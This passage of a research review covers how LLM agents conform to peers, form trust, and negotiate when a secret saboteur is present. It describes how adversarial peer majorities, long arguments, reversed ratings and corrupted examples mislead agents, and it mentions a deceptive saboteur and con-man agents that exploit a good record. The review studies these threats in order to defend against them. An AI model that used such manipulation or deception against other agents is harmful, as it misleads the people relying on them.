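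Hao and colleagues found that the agent changed its answer in 37% of cases after reflecting alone and in 47% after seeing its peers' answers. Over half of the changes in the second group were in cases where the agent had also changed its answer without peers. They therefore counted a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reflecting alone but adopted a peer's answer when it saw one. This happened in 29.3% of the cases where the agent had kept its answer alone. The measure excludes spontaneous changes, but it still includes changes the agent made because it judged its peers reliable.

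The baseline rate at which agents change their answers varies too much across models and prompts for experimenters to assume a value. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In a test on other questions, telling agents to reconsider produced about twice as many changes as just asking them to answer again.

#### Harmful and helpful changes

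*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compares good and bad answer changes in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones.

| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong (unanimous peers all wrong) | 15.6% | 62.9% |
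| Wrong answers that became right (unanimous peers all right) | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Wrong peers increased harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while right peers increased helpful ones by only 19. But part of this gap comes from the baseline, the mixed condition, where the right answer already had the most support. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Its helpful changes rose less only because they started at 55.6%, compared with 4.1% for harmful ones. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, with right peers increasing helpful changes by more than wrong peers increased harmful ones. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

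Hao and colleagues got a more favourable result by using the agents' real answers. Of the 960 changes they classed as strict conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. When at least one peer had the right answer, agents were about 9 percentage points more likely to make a helpful change than a harmful one, after adjusting for how many peers supported their first answer. But about half of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer on reflection had no correct peer.

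These results are compatible. Peers that unanimously give a wrong answer are very damaging. Peers that answer honestly don't always agree on a wrong answer, but an attacker that controls all of an agent's peers can make them do so.

Prompts that encourage independence tend to make agents resist good advice as well as bad. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, telling agents to reflect before finalising their answer cut harmful changes from 64% to 41% when all peers were wrong, but it also cut helpful changes from 53% to 33% when all peers were right. Hao and colleagues tested a prompt promoting independence on the cases where answers were most likely to change. It reduced both harmful and helpful changes and didn't measurably improve accuracy.

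#### Numbers, ability and length

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how one deciding agent responds to five peers when some of them argue for a wrong answer (*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*). All six agents used the same model. The table shows the decider's accuracy on difficult science questions and on questions where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information.

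| Peers arguing for a wrong answer | GPT-4o, science | Gemma 3 12B, science | GPT-4o, text doesn't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 38% | 97% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 98% |
| 2 | 48% | 34% | 96% |
| 3 | 41% | 20% | 83% |
| 4 | 29% | 10% | 38% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.5% | 17% |

Most models withstood one or two adversaries, but accuracy dropped sharply once adversaries were in the majority. More capable adversaries lowered accuracy further. When Ko and colleagues replaced three Qwen2.5 7B adversaries with the 14B version, deciders of either size became less accurate. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", although the decider saw only the arguments, not the names of the models that wrote them.

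Longer arguments helped even a single adversary. On questions where the text contained the answer, a Qwen2.5 14B decider lost about 10 points when the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. A Buyer that relies on such an agent could remove this advantage by limiting the length of each report, without having to identify the adversary.

The prompts probably exaggerated the effect, because an agent that followed a wrong majority was partly following instructions. The decider had instructions to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and, in the system prompts, to combine all perspectives into one conclusion.

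#### Newer models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed how often it chose each word. It then chose between two words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

With ten others, the models chose the group's word more often by 49 percentage points if they had already used it regularly as an alternative to their favourite, by 30 points if they had never used it but it was close in meaning to their favourite, and by zero if they had never used it and its meaning was far from their favourite's. Most of the effect was present with five others. For words the models had already used as alternatives, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

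Several words can fit a blank, so following the group in this task is often harmless. The results suggest the models yield mainly when they are unsure or the alternatives are close, which fits informational influence better than a general tendency to agree. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that an attacker might therefore lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

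### When agreement is worth following

Conforming to the group can make an agent more accurate because individual errors can cancel out. If seven agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 87% of the time. An agent that adopts the majority's answer would then improve its accuracy by 17 percentage points.

A single agent that never yields can make a group's estimate less accurate. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) models agents whose first opinions scatter around the truth. If n such agents have independent errors of variance σ² and equal influence, DeGroot averaging reduces the error variance to σ²/n. If one agent never changes its opinion, all the others end up adopting it, so the error variance stays at σ².

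Agents that share a model also tend to share its errors. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the variance of the average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] / n

With ρ = 0.5, seven agents are worth only 1.75 independent ones.

Hao and colleagues' results show that adding copies of a model can add little accuracy. A single GPT-4o agent answered 75.1% of 4,900 questions correctly, and a vote among five reached 76.2%. If the agents' errors had been independent and every question equally hard, the vote would have reached about 90%. Questions vary in difficulty, so even unrelated models would fall short of that, but the five copies disagreed on only 21% of the questions. Letting each agent reflect alone before a second vote raised accuracy to 77.35%. Having them exchange full reasoning instead gave the same accuracy but used 57% more tokens.

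Consultation helped more in Ko and colleagues' experiment, where reading the opinions of five honest copies of the model raised GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions from 47% to 54% but did not improve Qwen2.5 7B's.

Agents may also find errors more persuasive when they come from an agent running the same model. Ko and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 14B adversaries often misled Qwen deciders more than GPT-4o adversaries did, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. In Han and colleagues' star networks, the hub agreed more often with agents running its own model than with agents running another. Two copies of a model will often reach the same answer without consulting each other, so this agreement isn't necessarily favouritism.

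Mixing models makes their errors less alike but can add weaker judges. When Han and colleagues mixed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents, groups took longer to agree, and they were more accurate when GPT-4o agents were in the majority. A Buyer should therefore choose Witnesses that are competent and different from one another, and collect their answers before they see each other's. If the Buyer can find only copies of one model with an error correlation of 0.5, the average of their answers is never worth more than two independent opinions, however many copies it asks.

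## How language-model agents form and use trust

An agent built on a language model can judge a partner by reading a text record of past dealings, without using a formula. This helps only if the agent works out from the record who is reliable and then acts on that judgment. The agent's designer also has to decide whether to give it an explicit trust value.

### Peers that agreed in the past

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a quiz benchmark. A model answers each question alone, then answers again after seeing simulated peers' replies and a history of earlier rounds. In that history, peers gave the same answer as the model in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of rounds. The paper calls this percentage a trust level, but it measures agreement with the model, so a peer can score 100% while sharing all of the model's mistakes.

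In the current round, each peer does one of three things, chosen at random:

- Support: repeat the model's first answer.
- Hard opposition: give the most plausible wrong answer that the model didn't choose.
- Easy opposition: give the right answer if the model was wrong, or an implausible wrong one if it was right.

The peers' history of agreement influenced the models. Under hard opposition, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers when the peers had never agreed with it before, but 54.0% when they always had. Under easy opposition, it corrected 67.1% of its wrong answers at the lowest trust level and 72.5% at the highest. The peers' current answers had a larger effect. Across the models, the share of right answers kept was about 32 percentage points lower under hard opposition than under support.

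KAIROS measures how much a peer's record of agreement sways a model. It can't show whether the model used that record well, because a peer's trust level was unrelated to its behavior in the current round. Peers were right about a third of the time at every trust level, so any influence the record had in this quiz was misplaced.

Models usually lost accuracy by consulting these peers. Song and colleagues break the change down as follows:

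change in accuracy = share first wrong × share of those corrected − share first right × share of those lost

Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly alone, then corrects 40% of its errors and loses 25% of its right answers. Its accuracy changes by 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.25 = −0.055. An accurate agent can therefore become less accurate overall even if it is more likely to accept a correction than to be misled, because it has more right answers to lose than errors to fix.

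Training with reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but the best version still averaged less with peers (60.7%) than alone (65.6%). All the models were small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which newer models have superseded.

### Does the agent read the record at all?

A better test needs a history that predicts who is right. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave a model two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, with five earlier rounds to tell them apart. They trained two small models in this setting, rewarding only correct final answers, and then changed the peers in two ways:

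- Swapped roles: the peer that had always been right is now wrong, and the other is right. An agent that relies on the history should follow the wrong peer, so its accuracy should collapse.
- Both wrong: neither peer gives the right answer, so the agent has to rely on its own reasoning.

| Model and questions | Alone | One peer right | Roles swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peers give answers only* | | | | |
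| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, code | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, mathematics | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, code | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| *Peers also give reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, code | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, mathematics | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
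| Llama 3.2-3B, code | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the roles lowered accuracy by at most 11 points and raised it in three of the eight cases. This suggests that the models made little use of the history and evaluated the peers mainly by their current answers, even though the history had always identified the right peer during training.

The last column shows a different weakness. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 65% of the mathematics problems alone, but only 5% when both peers gave wrong answers. The training probably encouraged this, because one of the two peers was always right and the model never had to work out the answer itself. Other agents trained with at least one reliable partner may also do badly when all their partners are wrong.

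#### Judging the peers before seeing their answers

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability.
2. It sees this profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, and gives its own answer.

In the first stage, the model has not yet received the current answers, so they can't distract it. When peers gave only answers, this split raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on code from 50.0% to 75.7% without any training.

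In the trained version, the model must also name the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. When peers gave only their answers to mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 73.0% with one stage, 75.7% with two stages, and 81.1% with two stages and the extra reward. When peers also gave their reasoning, the scores were 86.5%, 94.6% and 100%.

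The reward works only if the stages are separate. Adding it to one-stage training lowered accuracy on mathematics from 73.0% to 62.2%, and on code from 75.7% to 55.4%. The model could see the new answers when it named a peer, so it learned to earn the reward by using clues in those answers instead of the history.

In a harder test, one of four peers was always right, while the other three gave answers with small, deliberate errors. The table shows accuracy on difficult science questions when peers gave only answers. Zhou and colleagues trained the two Qwen models and used the others as they were.

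| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | Two stages with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 55.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 52.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The test had only 40 questions, so each one is worth 2.5 points. An agent could score 100% by copying the reliable peer, so the top scores show skill at recognising that peer but are weak evidence of the agent's own judgement. When the peers were four different models answering as accurately as they could, the gains were smaller and less consistent. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 series have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the study.

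A peer with a good record could mislead a model that uses the history, as a con-man agent would. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the role swap with the two-stage method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%, which confirms that the model now relied on the record. They acknowledge the risk and leave changes in reliability to future work.

### Five negotiators and a saboteur

An agent that recognises the reliable peer in a quiz can copy its answer, but in a negotiation it also has to decide how its trust should affect its own offers and votes. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using five agents that played 20 games in a row together. In one game, the agents represented a logistics company, a transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board negotiating permits for freight hubs.

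A deal settles five issues with four options each. Every party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it needs. The parties take turns proposing deals, and the first deal that four of the five parties accept is final. If none passes within 15 rounds, the game ends without agreement.

One party secretly wants every game to end that way but must appear to bargain honestly. In the main setting, two of the four honest parties are hard bargainers, which tend to hold out for more than their minimum. In the other setting, only one is. Every game has at least seven possible deals that would satisfy all four honest parties, so they could always reach agreement without the saboteur.

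Agents don't see transcripts of earlier games. They carry over only a trust value for each other party, starting at 0.5, which they update after each game in one of three ways:

- Beta rule: the model counts positive and negative observations of each party, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal. A program turns the counts into shares that add up to 1 and updates the Beta value with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
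- Rubric: the model scores each party on five measures, including how often it cast a deciding vote against a deal and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The model chooses the weights.
- Free judgement: the model rates each party from 0 to 1 by its own criteria.

The last two methods feed the rating into a moving average that keeps 70% of the old trust value. If a party earns one positive and three negative observations in every game, the Beta rule lowers trust in it to 0.42 after one game and 0.33 after five. If the model instead rates the party at 0.25 each time, the moving average gives 0.43 and 0.29 after the same numbers of games.

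Each game adds one unit of evidence, so a party with no positive observations loses as much trust after one negative observation as after ten.

#### Finding the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both since superseded. The other models they tested either reached agreement in over 94% of games without any trust values or often accepted deals worth less than their minimum.

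By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Over all 20 games, Gemini was most accurate with free judgement (about 98%) and least accurate with the rubric (74 to 77%). The order was reversed for Grok, at 96 to 97% with the rubric and 75 to 89% with free judgement. The Beta rule came second for both models, at 90 to 95%.

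The starting value affected detection more than it affected the result of the negotiations. With Grok and free judgement, starting at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the detection rate by 14 points, but the agreement rates were similar, at 51.5% and 53.5%.

#### Why knowing was not enough

Giving agents their trust values without advice on how to use them did not significantly raise agreement for either model, in either setting, with any of the three methods. The clearest case is Gemini in the main setting, where its free judgement identified the saboteur almost every time, but it reached agreement in 47% of games, the same as without trust.

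Most failed games fell one vote short of a deal. A deal can survive only one rejection, and the saboteur's vote uses it up, so every honest party has to accept. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust in the main setting, a deal that would have satisfied all the honest parties failed because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases it noticed that its own vote was decisive. Some agents reasoned that the deal was lost anyway because the saboteur would vote against it.

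### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the agreement a group loses by not making the best use of the trust values it already has:

gap = highest possible agreement rate with the same model and trust values − actual agreement rate

The highest possible rate is the best rate that any instruction on using trust could achieve. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one does better than the current instruction, the gap is at least as large as the improvement.

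In one such instruction, the researchers told agents that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best they could get, and that waiting for a distrusted party to stop blocking might leave them worse off than settling. They also told proposers to count the votes they could realistically win. They then gave guided agents the trust values that unguided agents had formed, so that only the instruction differed.

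The table shows how often Grok reached agreement in games with one hard bargainer. Without trust values or guidance, it did so in 45.5% of them.

| Trust values | Without guidance | Same values with guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta rule | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points |
| Free judgement | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points |
| All fixed at 0.5 | Not tested | 49.0% | |
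| Random | Not tested | 55.5% | |

The last two rows are controls that show the effect of the guidance when the trust values contain no information about who the saboteur is. Under the same guidance, real trust values beat fixed ones by 12.5 to 17 points, so the information in them improved the results.

The guidance also seems to have helped on its own. Fixed values with guidance led to 13.5 points more agreement than Beta values without it, nearly half of the 30.5-point difference. Random values led to even more agreement, and real values beat them by only 6 to 10.5 points. Part of the effect the study measures as unused trust may therefore come from ordinary negotiating advice, such as not holding out too long.

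When Grok agents formed their own trust values under guidance, those using the Beta rule or free judgement agreed in 68.5% of games. The extra agreements benefited the honest parties, whose average gain above their minimum was 43 to 45% higher than without trust.

In the main setting, the same comparison found a difference of only 3.5 to 8 points for Grok, which could be chance. The study found no gap for Gemini, whose agreement rate changed by −3.5 to 4 points with guidance across both settings. This doesn't show that Gemini used its trust values well, because its hard bargainers ignored or overrode them in 74 to 94% of the votes that blocked an acceptable deal, compared with 10 to 16% for Grok. A different instruction might still reveal a gap.

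A designer who gives an agent a trust value should therefore also specify how the agent should act on it. The Buyer's rule is the threshold L / (G + L). The negotiators had no such rule, and receiving a trust value changed their reasoning more than their results.

### Reputation and cooperation

Trust values may be easier to use when an agent can avoid a bad partner. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents this option in a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes short descriptions of its partner and itself, each with a score from −1 to 1. It can gossip about the partner to other agents, and it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. The model makes all these updates itself, without a formula.

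The researchers tested groups of 20 agents, all using GPT-4o mini, an older small model, in three situations. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. In the second, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money with another, and the agent receiving the money could break its promise about how to share the proceeds. The table shows the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds of five runs.

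| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Reputation made a large difference, but gossip added little once agents kept reputations. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off defectors. In the energy-saving runs, about 90% of gossip was positive, so agents seldom received warnings about bad partners.

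These results don't show that the score itself was useful. Each reputation combined a number with a written description, and the prompts drew agents' attention to how others saw them. Ren and colleagues didn't run a control with fixed or random reputations, as the negotiation study did, so the agents might have cooperated partly because the prompts made reputation seem important. Some agents started out self-interested, but none had instructions to build a good reputation and then exploit it.

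### Reasoning over a network of trust

An agent that knows few partners directly may have to infer trust from a network of other agents' ratings. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They generated small trust graphs, usually with five agents, and asked the models about five properties of trust, including its asymmetry and its dependence on context.

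Two tasks involved chains of trust. Suppose the Buyer trusts Witness 1 at level 4 and Witness 1 trusts the Seller at level 2. The benchmark's answer is the lowest level in the chain, which is 2. If a second chain through Witness 2 has levels 3 and 5, its value is 3, and the combined answer is the range from 2 to 3.

With the best prompts, which included the rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at least 97% of questions correctly on every task, showing that a model can apply a rule it has been given. Without rules or examples, the same model got 5% right on single chains, and the best of the seven models in that comparison got 57%. Researchers disagree about how trust should fade along a chain, and the weakest-link rule is only one convention, so the low scores don't necessarily show poor reasoning.

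The models' accuracy on single chains stayed above 90% at every graph size tested, but their accuracy on combining several chains dropped substantially in larger graphs. It also dropped in denser graphs, which contain more chains to find. Questions about timing became harder as the ratings covered a longer period. GPT-5, the only model in the study designed for long step-by-step reasoning, did better than the others but took much longer.

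#### Real ratings and false ones

For real networks, Wang and colleagues kept the graphs small by giving each model only the ratings closest to the two agents in question. On Epinions, a network of product reviewers with over 700,000 trust ratings, each model received at most ten ratings. They compared the models with rule-based methods and with graph neural networks, which learn patterns from known ratings.

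With three worked examples, DeepSeek-V3 predicted 88.1% of Epinions ratings correctly, the same as the best graph network, which had trained on more than 500,000 examples. On a network of software developers, it scored 66.9%, compared with 74.4% for the graph network and 63.3% for the best method based on fixed rules. A language model therefore suits a new market with few ratings. In an established market, a trained network is at least as accurate and far faster, since it can judge thousands of pairs in under a second, while a language model takes several seconds for each.

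The language models were easy to mislead with false ratings. On Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of anonymous currency traders, DeepSeek-V3's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to trust and distrust, fell as follows:

- By 11 points when attackers reversed 30% of the ratings it saw.
- By 22 points when the reversed ratings also carried recent dates, which the model took as a sign of current behaviour.
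- By 36 points when all three worked examples had the wrong answer.

A defence that filtered suspicious ratings by date, corrected inconsistencies and added adversarial examples to the prompt recovered 3, 15 and 29 points respectively. Most of the damage from ordinary false ratings therefore remained. The attacks resemble bad-mouthing and ballot-stuffing, but attacking the examples is new, because a fixed formula doesn't use examples. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the newer models that have replaced those in this study are harder to fool.

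### A fixed rule or the model's judgement

A designer can let the model judge a partner freely, or have it report evidence to a rule that computes trust. Sarker and colleagues compare these options most directly.

The Beta rule is easier to audit because agents using it had to cite the rounds behind their counts, and anyone with the counts can recompute the trust value. The researchers recomputed the values to test other forgetting factors without rerunning the negotiations. Across all six model versions, the saboteur ranked lowest in 86.5% of assessments with a factor of 0.5, 91.0% with 0.9 and 89.8% without forgetting.

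With free judgement, the meaning of a trust value can shift from one game to the next. Gemini and Grok changed the weights of their criteria after 98 to 99% of games, and moved about 30% of the total weight each time. A fall in trust from 0.7 to 0.6 might then reflect a change in the partner, in the criteria or in both.

When agents judged trust freely, their scores also depended on their role. Under guidance, Grok's hard bargainers trusted the saboteur at 0.56 on average, while its other honest agents trusted it at 0.31. Hard bargainers often took constant rejection as a sign of reliability, while the others took it as unwillingness to cooperate. With the Beta rule, the difference between roles was at most 0.06 for any model.

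Performance was somewhat steadier across models with the Beta rule, though less so than the paper's summary suggests. Among the six model versions in the main setting, the Beta rule's lowest detection rate was 74%, for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. The lowest rates were 54% for the rubric and 48% for free judgement, both for GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning. But with the same Grok version, free judgement detected the saboteur 93 to 97% of the time.

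Free judgement can also respond to behaviour that a rule doesn't cover. Gemini's free judgement lowered trust in the saboteur to about 0.2 by the last game, while the Beta rule left it between 0.42 and 0.51. The Beta rule's instructions excluded rejections and unmet demands from negative evidence, which probably protected honest hard bargainers but also kept trust in the saboteur higher. An agent with a trust cutoff of 0.4 would have rejected the saboteur under free judgement and accepted it under the rule, even though both methods usually ranked it last.

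The rule makes only the calculation transparent, because the model still determines what qualifies as a broken commitment. Both methods also require the model to read the saboteur's explanations of its votes, so a persuasive excuse could distort either the counts or a free rating.

In the negotiations, the choice of method mattered less than the guidance. Across 16 comparisons of agreement rates and gains, the Beta rule differed significantly from the other two methods only once, when agents had no guidance. A designer can therefore use the Beta rule to calculate the trust value and have the model add a written note on anything the counts leave out, such as a party that rejects every deal the others could accept.
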